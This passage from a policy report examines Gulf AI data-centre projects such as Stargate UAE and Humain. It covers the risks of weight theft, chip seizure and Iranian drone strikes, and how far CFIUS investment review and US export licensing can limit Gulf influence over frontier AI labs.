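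## What data centres in the Gulf put at risk

Running a model in Abu Dhabi, unlike selling its outputs there, puts its weights within the host country's reach. The dangers Aschenbrenner described, which are theft, seizure and leverage, depend on what the labs and their partners have built in the region, and by December 2026 that was much less than they had announced.

### The projects in December 2026

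Stargate UAE is the furthest along. G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished the first two buildings, which will hold 200 megawatts of computing equipment, a fifth of the planned gigawatt. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before use. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

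*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and company disclosures, names G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The first 200 megawatts should provide as much computing power as about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. Epoch expects the full gigawatt, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, in January 2028. That date is quite uncertain because the latest satellite image is from November 2025, before the Iran war, and shows no clear sign of a third building.

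Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the wider five-gigawatt campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). The whole kingdom had 467 megawatts of data centres in total in early 2026. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026), and expect to open that part in 2028 (界面新闻, *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设*, 2026). In October Humain invited bids to build another site in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

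xAI's Saudi project is the hardest to assess. xAI and Humain announced a data centre of about 500 megawatts in November 2025, and Hancock still listed xAI among Humain's partners in September 2026, but it is unclear whether construction has started. Humain has also agreed an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. That customer may or may not be xAI.

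| Project | Planned | Working | Owner | Operator | Chip supplier | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | None; first 200 MW in commissioning | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Nvidia | OpenAI |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | None | Consortium led by G42 | Unclear | Unclear | American cloud companies and other approved providers |
| Oxagon | 1.5 GW | None; first 100 MW due in 2028 | Humain and DataVolt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
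| Riyadh (Al-Saad) | 100 MW, perhaps 200 MW | None; out to tender | Humain | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI's Saudi project | About 500 MW | Unclear | Humain | Unclear | Nvidia | xAI |

### Theft of the weights

Stargate UAE was not yet running in early December, so it put no model at risk. But some model weights are probably in the country already, because in August OpenAI began offering to process its Emirati business customers' requests within the UAE.

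Gulf data centres will probably come to hold the weights of frontier models. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, as saying that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI's promise to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America does not prevent it from sending weights abroad. The company could train a model in Texas, keep its largest data centres there, and still send a copy of the model to Abu Dhabi.

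Someone inside the building has more options than a hacker on another continent, who has to get through the lab's network defences and then send out a very large file unnoticed. A technician could take a storage drive, clip a probe onto a server's circuit board, or swap a spare part for one that an intelligence agency has altered. The host government can place its own people among the guards and repair crews or order local employees to help. If G42 owns the chips, its staff may also have ordinary reasons to open the machines.

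Encryption deals with the simplest of these thefts. If the lab encrypts the weights in storage and keeps the keys in America, a stolen drive is useless. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Newer chips partly solve this with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts any data that leaves the chip. The lab can refuse the key at any time, and releases it only after the machine has sent a signed message proving that it is genuine and running approved software.

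This protection is weakest against someone who can touch the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys used to sign messages confirming that a machine is protected. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers attacked, do not design the protection to resist physical tampering.

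On-site controls have to cover that gap. The operator can seal the racks, film every repair, require two people in the room and bring in its own guards. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it through a connection capped at one megabyte a second would take nearly 12 days, long enough for someone to notice. But a busy site may need a faster connection, and a cap would not stop someone from walking out with a drive.

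Such measures would probably stop a dishonest employee. A government with years of access to the building is much harder to stop, and the measures may at most make detection likely. If caught, the UAE would risk its chip supply and its alliance with Washington. Outsiders cannot judge how strong the measures are because the Commerce Department has not published the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it set for G42 and Humain. The Middle East Institute has urged the department to publish them.

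### What a host could do with seized chips

If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the Emirati government could take control of them just by locking out OpenAI and Oracle, without having to seize them from an American company.

If the host seized the machines, OpenAI could withhold its encryption keys, and its model would be unreadable after the machines restarted unless the host had already stolen a copy. The host could still run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes as not too far behind the leaders in quality. Seizure is therefore dangerous even if the host has not stolen OpenAI's model, though less so.

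A host that broke with Washington would have trouble with repairs because it would lose most of its suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a Washington think tank's survey of state-backed projects, found American companies at nearly every level of most projects, from chips and servers to cloud software. The chips would not stop working immediately, though, and Khazna's engineers, who put up the buildings, could probably keep the power and cooling going.

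The missing parts would matter more if the host wanted to train large models than if it only wanted to run existing ones. To answer users' questions, an operator runs many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. When a chip fails, the operator switches off that group and the others carry on. Technicians could take parts from some servers to repair others, and the site would lose capacity gradually. But training a large model ties thousands of chips together in a single calculation, so one failure can halt all of them. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. A crew without spare parts or the manufacturer's help would find interruptions at that rate very hard to manage.

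### The seizure calculation with current numbers

The Gulf's real share of the relevant compute is far smaller than the 25% in Aschenbrenner's example. Epoch estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the total tripled that year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average annual growth since 2022 slightly higher. If the total keeps tripling every year, it will reach about 60 million at the end of 2026 and 180 million a year later.

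The low estimate below for the Gulf in 2026 counts only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The high estimate assumes 500 megawatts of equally modern chips, to allow for Ajman, Humain and the American cloud companies' own sites.

The 2030 figures are much rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's compute. It counts almost 24 gigawatts in large announcements from six of those countries, including 8.5 in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If those two countries had the same share of the 11%, they would hold about 4% of the world's compute. The Middle East Institute is more optimistic and thinks the Gulf monarchies could take 5% to 10% of new capacity. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that the region was ever going to host more than about 10%, because its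 economies, workforces and power grids are small.

| Case | Gulf compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of world | Simulated researchers, if the rest of the world runs 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, low | 0.25 million | 0.4% | 0.4 million |
| End of 2026, high | 0.63 million | 1% | 1 million |
| January 2028, Stargate UAE complete | 2 million | 1.1% | 1.1 million |
| 2030, from announced plans | – | About 4% | About 4 million |
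| 2030, most optimistic forecast | – | 10% | 11 million |
| Aschenbrenner's example | – | 25% | 33 million |

The last column uses the 100 million simulated researchers from Aschenbrenner's exchange with Patel. Nobody can run anything like that many today.

Seizing the Gulf data centres now would barely reduce America's lead in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Even on the high estimate, the United States has more than 70 times as much compute as the Gulf.

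The Gulf's compute is more worrying when compared with China's. If the UAE and its neighbours let China use every chip in the high estimate for 2026, China's total compute would rise by about a tenth. If the Gulf held 10% of the world's compute in 2030 and China still held about 10%, access to the Gulf's chips would double China's total. The case for limiting how much compute the Gulf hosts is therefore much stronger for the 2030 plans than for existing data centres.

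Some published rankings make the Gulf's computing capacity look far larger. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100 equivalents. That is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the figure must include unbuilt data centres.

The share of world compute also doesn't distinguish between training a model and using one. Training depends on how many chips a host has in one place. The largest working AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A training run that took three months there would take almost a year and a half on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, even if nothing broke. The finished Stargate UAE cluster would be larger than Colossus 2 is today, but American sites are growing too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1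 million H100 equivalents at that site alone by the end of 2028.

For running models, 200 megawatts is a lot. It equals about 15% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and customers. That is probably more than enough to run a capable model for every ministry, police force and intelligence agency in a country of about 11 million people. Aschenbrenner was right that an operator can switch chips from serving users to training, but in the next year or two a host that seized them would gain far more from running an existing model than from training one.

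### How much a lab would lose if the site closed

If the UAE shut Stargate UAE today, OpenAI would lose no computing power it now uses. Once the first 200 megawatts are running, a closure would take away 3% to 4% of OpenAI's capacity, based on outside forecasts that the company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that adds 3% to 4% in roughly ten days.

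OpenAI's exposure grows with the site. The company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, a complete Stargate UAE would be about 8% of the total, or five weeks of growth at the pace the forecast implies. Losing it would harm OpenAI, which could not immediately find empty buildings elsewhere. Customers who need their data to stay in the UAE would also lose their service, but the largest of them is probably the government of Abu Dhabi, which would cut off its own service by closing the site.

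xAI could be more exposed if its Saudi project goes ahead, because 500 megawatts is two-fifths of what Colossus 2 draws. It doesn't seem desperate for capacity, though. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of its older Memphis data centre to Anthropic.

A threat to close a data centre therefore gives a Gulf government less power over a lab than a threat to skip the next funding round. A government that hosts a lab's data centre and invests in the lab could make both threats.

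### The Iranian strikes

The worst damage to a Gulf data centre so far came from Iran, which neither hosted the site nor owned any of it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS reported damage to the buildings, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

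Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region. AWS confirmed the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* notes that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down at about the same time, though the bank did not blame AWS. AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions. In September, more than six months after the strikes, its website still listed disruption in the Gulf.

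None of these were AI data centres, but Iran has threatened one. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and appeared to show its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

The UAE has since been revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Builders will probably finish the first phase where it stands, with added protection from air attack. The other four gigawatts will probably go to several places around the country instead of one campus. Officials are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, and extra power and cooling. G42 says that work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the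 details.

Spreading the campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but also harder to guard against theft, because each additional site needs its own guards, inspectors and trusted technicians. Dispersal also makes the compute less useful for training, since chips in different emirates cannot work together as closely as chips in one building. It would not protect the Gulf's undersea cables either, and Steptoe points out that the region's plans to sell computing power abroad depend on them.

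Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, while insurers also reduced how much they would cover. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war. On Epoch's figures, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion with its chips, so insuring all of it at that price would cost $190 million. Such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so an owner could afford the cover if it lasted a year, though it would cost about a month's earnings.

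Analysts disagree about how long the damage to investor confidence will last. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects lenders to remember the attacks even if the conflict cools, and some projects to move to safer countries. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran meant to frighten off investors and failed. Humain says its timetable has not changed, and the Saudi and Emirati announcements of autumn 2026 fit the institute's view better. But Gulf governments are providing most of the money for the announced projects, which makes them a poor test of whether foreign investors have lost confidence.

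Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had warned in the *Washington Post*, before the attacks, that drones made the Gulf a dangerous place for important AI data centres. Aschenbrenner said much less about this danger, mainly because he was asking who would end up with superintelligence. A dictatorship gains what America has built if the host steals the weights or takes the chips, but nobody gains the model if a third country bombs the building, and the lab still has copies elsewhere. His argument also depended on distrust of the host, and the UAE was itself a victim of the attacks.

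Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf add little to the case for state control of the labs. They are a reason to build elsewhere, whoever runs the company. Iran justified the strikes by pointing to American government support for the sector, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. Iran would have a better excuse to attack a site that belonged to a government-run lab.

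### Whether building in the Gulf saves time or money

There is little evidence that building in the Gulf gives the labs quick construction or cheap power, the usual explanations for why they accept these dangers.

Speed matters most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. At that rate, the UAE's two-month lead before the war was worth roughly $100 million on a project worth about $10 billion.

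Stargate's own sites are a more direct comparison. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months. In Abu Dhabi, Khazna began clearing land in June 2025 and took about 18 months to finish the first two buildings. They were still not in service in early December, when Abilene had already grown to 824 megawatts. The war may explain some of the difference. Humain and DataVolt began work at Oxagon in late summer 2026 and expect to open in 2028, so the site will be little faster to build than Abu Dhabi, if at all. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to build faster.

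Building in the Gulf does not save much money either. Chips and servers make up most of the cost, and they sell for similar prices everywhere. MEED puts the construction contract for Humain's Riyadh site at about $1 billion for 100 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what Epoch's figures imply for a complete site of that size. Even if Gulf builders charged 20% less than American ones, the total cost would fall by only about 5%. Electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States, according to a researcher Epoch cites, and in the Carnegie model electricity costs amount to less than 5% of an American data centre's revenue anyway.

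The war further weakens the financial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that in a mild scenario, with a six-month delay and slightly higher construction and insurance costs, a data centre in the UAE returns 1.7% less than one in America. In a long war it returns 7.8% less, and the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries they compare. Both scenarios assume insurance at a tenth to a fifth of the wartime price the researchers quote, so they may overstate returns in the Gulf.

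A better argument for building abroad is that a lab that cannot get a grid connection in Texas might reasonably look to Abu Dhabi. The Asia Group cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that about half of the American data centres planned for that year faced delay or cancellation, because transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to arrive. In the Carnegie model, one extra year of delay drops the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE.

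The Gulf also has to build its own grid. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that in November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for 25 megawatts of chips and up to $373 million for power connections that could serve a gigawatt. The lender evidently expects power to limit Humain more than chips will.

Epoch suggests another motive for planning data centres in the Gulf, which is to win over investors there. That would explain why labs build in the region for such a small technical advantage. It would also mean that labs would lose little computing power under a rule keeping their most advanced models out of the region, though some might lose an investor.

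## Whether investment review can contain the risk

If labs plan data centres in the Gulf partly to attract investors there, what those investors get in return matters as much as where the data centres are. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review those terms, attach conditions to a foreign purchase of shares, or refer the purchase to the president, who can block it or seek to have it undone. But Congress gave the committee authority over only some transactions, excluding small stakes that carry no special rights.

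### How a review works

The Treasury secretary chairs CFIUS, a committee of government departments. Under the U.S. Code, its voting members are the Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State, Justice and Energy. The labor secretary and the director of national intelligence take part without a vote, and the president can add other members. In *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), the Congressional Research Service counted nine Cabinet members on the committee. Any member that sees an unresolved security concern must propose a response, so an investor has to satisfy several departments with different priorities.

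A full case can have four stages:

1. **Filing.** The investor and the company submit a written notice. They can instead send a short declaration of about five pages, which the committee must answer within 30 days, but the answer may be a request for the full notice.
2. **Review.** The committee has 45 days. The director of national intelligence has 30 days to analyse any threat from the deal.
3. **Investigation.** The committee takes up to 45 more days if it finds a risk that nobody has dealt with. It normally does so as well if a foreign government would gain control of the company. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days.
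4. **Presidential decision.** If the committee refers the case, the president has 15 days to announce a decision.

A case should take at most 120 days after the committee accepts the notice, but many take longer because the parties can withdraw the notice with the committee's permission and file again.

While a case is open, the committee can suspend a deal that has not closed. It can also negotiate or impose conditions, such as limits on what the investor may see, and fine a party that breaks them. Only the president can prohibit a deal, after which the attorney general can ask a court to make the investor sell. To do so, the president must find credible evidence that the investor might harm national security and must judge that other laws would not give enough protection. The statute bars courts from reviewing those findings. Investors who expect to lose usually sell or withdraw before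 the president decides.

### Which stakes the committee can reach

CFIUS can review any purchase that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* defines control more by an investor's rights than by the size of its stake. An investor with 7% of the votes and the right to end the company's major contracts has control, and so does one with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not. The committee also considers whether several investors belong to the same foreign state, so it could look at MGX's and Mubadala's shares in Anthropic together.

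A law of 2018 extended the committee's reach to some stakes that fall short of control. Under *Covered investment*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the investor must gain at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place at its meetings, or the right to nominate someone to it;
- a part in decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, other than by voting its shares.

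The company must also be of a sensitive kind, which under the Code of Federal Regulations includes businesses that develop critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about American citizens.

Filing is usually voluntary, though the committee can open a case itself if it learns of an unreported deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations* section requires filing in two situations. The first is a large purchase by a foreign state. Under the *Substantial interest* section, the investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive company, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The second is a deal of any size that gives the investor control or any of the rights listed above, if the company has a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. The parties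 must file at least 30 days before such a deal.

### A Gulf fund buys 2% of a lab

Suppose a Gulf state fund buys 2% of a frontier lab. At Anthropic's first-day closing price, the stake would cost about $35 billion. The fund receives only shares, votes and regular financial accounts.

CFIUS has no authority over this purchase. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the sections that follow it exclude a passive holding of up to 10% from the definition of control, whatever it costs. In one of their examples, a foreign investor buys 7% of a sensitive company on the open market, and the committee cannot review the purchase. Financial accounts do not count as technical information. The fund's ownership by a foreign government makes no difference.

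Suppose the lab also lets one of the fund's employees attend board meetings without a vote. Under the regulations, the committee can review almost the same case, in which a 4% holder has an observer at a company that makes a critical technology. The fund's 2% stake is far below the 25% threshold in the rule on foreign states, so the duty to report the deal depends on whether the lab has technology that it would need a licence to export to the fund.

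| What the fund gets with its 2% | If the lab has no export-controlled technology | If the lab needs a licence to export its technology to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and financial accounts | No review possible | No review possible |
| Details of how the lab trains its models | Probably no review possible | Review possible and filing mandatory, if the details concern that technology |
| An observer at board meetings | Review possible if the lab holds sensitive personal data; filing voluntary | Review possible; filing mandatory |
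| A veto over the dismissal of senior executives | Review possible; filing voluntary | Review possible; filing mandatory |

The second row matters most for a frontier lab. Under the statute, technical information counts only if it concerns critical infrastructure or is needed to make a critical technology. Critical technologies are mostly items on the government's export control lists. If the Commerce Department has not listed a lab's training methods, the lab could probably explain them to a foreign shareholder without giving CFIUS grounds for a review.

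If a foreign fund bought a passive 2% stake this year and negotiated an observer seat next year, CFIUS could review the change in its rights as a new transaction.

### What a lab has on the control lists

SpaceX is the clearest case, because rockets are on the lists. Because xAI is now part of SpaceX, an investor interested only in AI also buys into a rocket company. Humain's small stake remains outside review if it is purely passive, but SpaceX could not give Humain an observer seat without filing first.

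OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. A lab that designs its own AI chips, as Google does and OpenAI has begun to do, probably has controlled technology in that part of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold a great deal of personal information about Americans, including what users tell their chatbots about their health. The regulations treat a company that collects medical information about five million customers as sensitive, so both probably qualify on that ground alone. Qualifying on that ground would let CFIUS review a deal that gives a foreign investor an observer seat, but would not require the parties to file.

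It is uncertain whether model weights count as a critical technology. Biden's diffusion rule would probably have classed the weights of the most powerful unpublished models as one, so a lab that offered a Gulf fund a board observer seat would have had to file with CFIUS. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it also weakened the main legal basis for making the labs report such deals.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's two models probably does not fill the gap, since the CFIUS definition refers to items on the control lists and the order dealt with two named products. Timing is also a problem, because the parties apply the lists as they stood when they agreed the deal. A technology that the government lists a month later does not require them to file. That rule suits industries whose sensitive products change slowly.

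### Rain AI and Cerebras

The two closest cases on record both involve American companies that design AI chips, a technology the export lists clearly cover.

Rain AI was a San Francisco start-up trying to build chips that work somewhat like a brain. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in it. Sam Altman had already invested some of his own money. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, an American investment firm, bought them. The government gave no public explanation.

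The sale shows that officials can remove a Gulf investor well after a deal has closed, and without a public order from the president. But removing an investor who put part of $25 million into a start-up does the government little harm. Forcing MGX to sell shares worth tens of billions of dollars would offend an ally and unsettle the lab's other investors.

Cerebras, a California company that makes unusually large AI chips, had much closer ties to the Gulf. G42 provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024 and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. The companies notified CFIUS, then changed the terms so that G42 would get non-voting shares. Cerebras stated in its September 2024 prospectus that they had asked to withdraw the notice because they thought the deal no longer needed review. The committee kept the case open, which held up the company's stock-market listing. On 31 March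 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

G42 was just as important to Cerebras as a customer after it gave up its voting rights. Cerebras got seven-eighths of its revenue from G42, so it had a strong reason to keep G42 happy. The published change to the deal covered only G42's shares, and CFIUS does not review ordinary sales. Cerebras depended on a Gulf partner far more than any frontier lab is known to.

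### The missing review of a frontier lab

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has become public. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the law exempts filings from freedom of information requests and forbids officials to publish them. Congressional leaders and the heads of a few committees are notified of completed cases and can ask for briefings, but they must also keep the information confidential. The public learned of the Rain AI review from a press report, and of the Cerebras review because the company was preparing to sell shares.

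The Gulf funds may well have taken no rights that would allow a review. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf, which is almost exactly what the regulations exclude from review. The labs' lawyers know which rights would allow one and have good reason to keep them out of the deals. If they did, the rules have worked in one respect, since the prospect of a review probably helped to keep Gulf funds off the labs' boards.

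FTX's bankruptcy did not prevent a review of Mubadala's purchase of its Anthropic shares, because the statute tells the committee to cover deals that arise from a bankruptcy. But a buyer who got only FTX's shares and no special rights would have been outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if the buyer was Saudi. Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi buyers, which the law did not require.

### What review leaves out

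CFIUS covers purchases of American businesses, and most of the labs' dealings in the Gulf are not purchases of that kind. The regulations exclude the purchase of an American company's office that is entirely abroad. They also exclude a long-term contract to buy everything an armoured-vehicle maker produces, a licence to build the vehicles with its technology, and the purchase of a company's proprietary software without its staff or customer lists. By the same reasoning, a Gulf government could host a lab's models, subscribe to them, or buy a copy of the weights without CFIUS being able to intervene, and only export controls could stop the sale of the weights.

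A joint venture abroad can be an exception. The committee can review the deal if an American company contributes an existing business, including its intellectual property, to a venture that a foreign partner controls. It could probably review a lab's transfer of one of its divisions to a company run by G42. Stargate UAE does not appear to involve such a transfer, because G42 is building a new data centre that OpenAI will use.

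In the United States, CFIUS could review MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers if the deal gave MGX enough rights, but it would have little authority over data centres that MGX built from scratch away from sensitive government sites.

A foreign state can also invest in a lab indirectly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds*, it can put money into an American-managed fund that owns part of a lab, and sit on the fund's advisory board, without review, provided it has no control over the fund and no special access to the lab. The exemption is reasonable for a pension fund that wants a return, but it allows a Gulf state to hold more of a lab than published lists of investors suggest. Congress gave the committee authority over deals designed to avoid review, but officials have to discover them first.

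A separate Treasury programme covers American investment abroad, but it is aimed at China. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal open for comment until 7 December, describes existing rules for investments in "countries of concern", so far China, Hong Kong and Macau. The programme would not ordinarily cover a deal like Microsoft's investment in G42. It has received about 100 notifications in 21 months.

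Clearance is close to permanent. Once the committee has told the parties that its review is finished, it can reopen the case only if someone gave it false or incomplete information, or seriously broke a condition and no other remedy would do. A company's growing importance is not grounds for reopening. A stake with an observer seat that seemed harmless when a lab was selling a weak chatbot would stay cleared after the lab built something far more dangerous. The committee could review the investment again only if the investor sought new rights.

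Officials have to monitor compliance with conditions for as long as the conditions apply. The statute requires a monitoring plan for each agreement, which states who will check compliance, how often, and whether an outside monitor will help. The plans are confidential. Officials can easily check that an investor has given up a board seat, but it is close to impossible to check that nobody at a lab has described a training method to a visitor from Abu Dhabi, and they would depend heavily on the lab to report its own breaches.

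### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries. It also called for conditions that a company can complete by a set date, instead of open-ended duties. That approach works for selling a subsidiary or removing Huawei equipment, but it suits a frontier lab badly because keeping an investor away from research is an open-ended duty.

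The faster process is the Known Investor Program. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) traces it from the February policy to a Treasury announcement in May 2025 and then a pilot. An investor would answer a long questionnaire before it had a particular deal in mind, so that officials would already know who it was when it filed. Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reported in September that the programme should start in 2027.

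Taking part in the Known Investor Program would not exempt an investor from filing or guarantee approval, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Officials might even learn more than they do now, because the Treasury's proposal would have investors disclose their partners and business in adversary countries, and where their hardware and software come from, according to Milbank's *CFIUS Proposes Known Investor Program* (2026). Pillsbury (2026) expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk.

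Abu Dhabi's funds would be a hard test of that questionnaire. MGX could truthfully report few Chinese partners of its own, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees Lunate, the fund that bought G42's Chinese investments. If officials vetted only MGX, the programme would speed up deals by an investor they only partly understood. Asking about everything Sheikh Tahnoon directs would tell them more than a review of any single deal is likely to show. Either way, the programme would not affect passive stakes, for which investors do not have to file.

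The July 2026 rule on the UAE also reduced the number of deals that investors must report. The Federal Register notice moved the country into a favoured group for exports and made several licence exceptions available to it. The CFIUS regulations waive mandatory filing when some of those exceptions would let the target company send its technology to the investor. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) lists the reduction in filing duties among the rule's main effects. It is unclear how many filings the rule has prevented.

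The waiver probably does little for MGX so far. The most important exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers only recipients on an approved list. Emirati government agencies are on the list, but state-owned companies are not unless the Commerce Department names them, and it has not named MGX. An Emirati ministry could buy a stake with an observer seat in a lab without having to file, if the lab's technology qualified for the exception. MGX would still have to file for the same deal unless another exception applied. The department could change that by adding MGX to the list.

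G42 gained more when the Commerce Department approved it and its cloud company, Core42, to receive advanced chips without individual licences until April 2027. If G42 now sought an observer seat at a company like Cerebras, the company's chips would probably no longer make a CFIUS filing compulsory, though its chip designs might. CFIUS could still open a case, but only if it learned of the deal.

### Whether the tool is weak or little used

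Once CFIUS has jurisdiction over a deal, it can stop it before closing or pursue it years later, and the president's decision is almost impossible to challenge. Whether CFIUS is too weak for the frontier labs therefore depends on who could extend its jurisdiction and whether they have tried.

Investment review is little used for technical secrets and boardroom seats, and officials could extend it considerably without Congress. The Commerce Department could add the weights of the most capable models, and the methods for training them, to the control lists. The diffusion rule was a large step in this direction. The Treasury secretary, as the committee's chair, can formally recommend technologies for listing. Once the training methods were listed, the committee could review an investment that gave a foreign investor access to them, and an investment that came with an observer seat would normally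 require a filing. The committee could also lower the 25% threshold for foreign states to 10%, the statutory minimum.

Congress deliberately left passive stakes out of foreign investment review. The latest amendment in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* dates from January 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress could require foreign states to report any stake in a frontier lab, even one without special rights, and let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States review those above 1% or 2%. Such a law would reveal holdings that investors now keep private. It would probably lead to few forced sales, since a passive 2% stake gives a fund little that officials could object to.

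Investment review has the most difficulty reaching the pressure that comes from a lab's need for money. If CFIUS can review a deal, it can demand the side agreements, so officials could read a fund's written promise to invest in exchange for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But if an investor only hints that it may skip the next funding round, there is no agreement or purchase to review. Its influence might fit the broad definition of control, which includes power through "other means", but only if it could decide important matters, and a hint from a 2% shareholder falls well short of that. Congress could instead require labs to report what state investors ask of them between funding rounds, but officials would then have to judge whether a lab that needed the money was reporting everything.

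## Whether export licensing can contain the risk

CFIUS has no power over a data centre that a Gulf company builds at home, but the company needs American chips to run frontier models there at scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which foreign buyers can have them. This gives Washington leverage over the data centre that it lacks over a passive shareholder, who can buy 2% of a lab without government approval.

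### How a chip licence works

An exporter starts by classifying the chip. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

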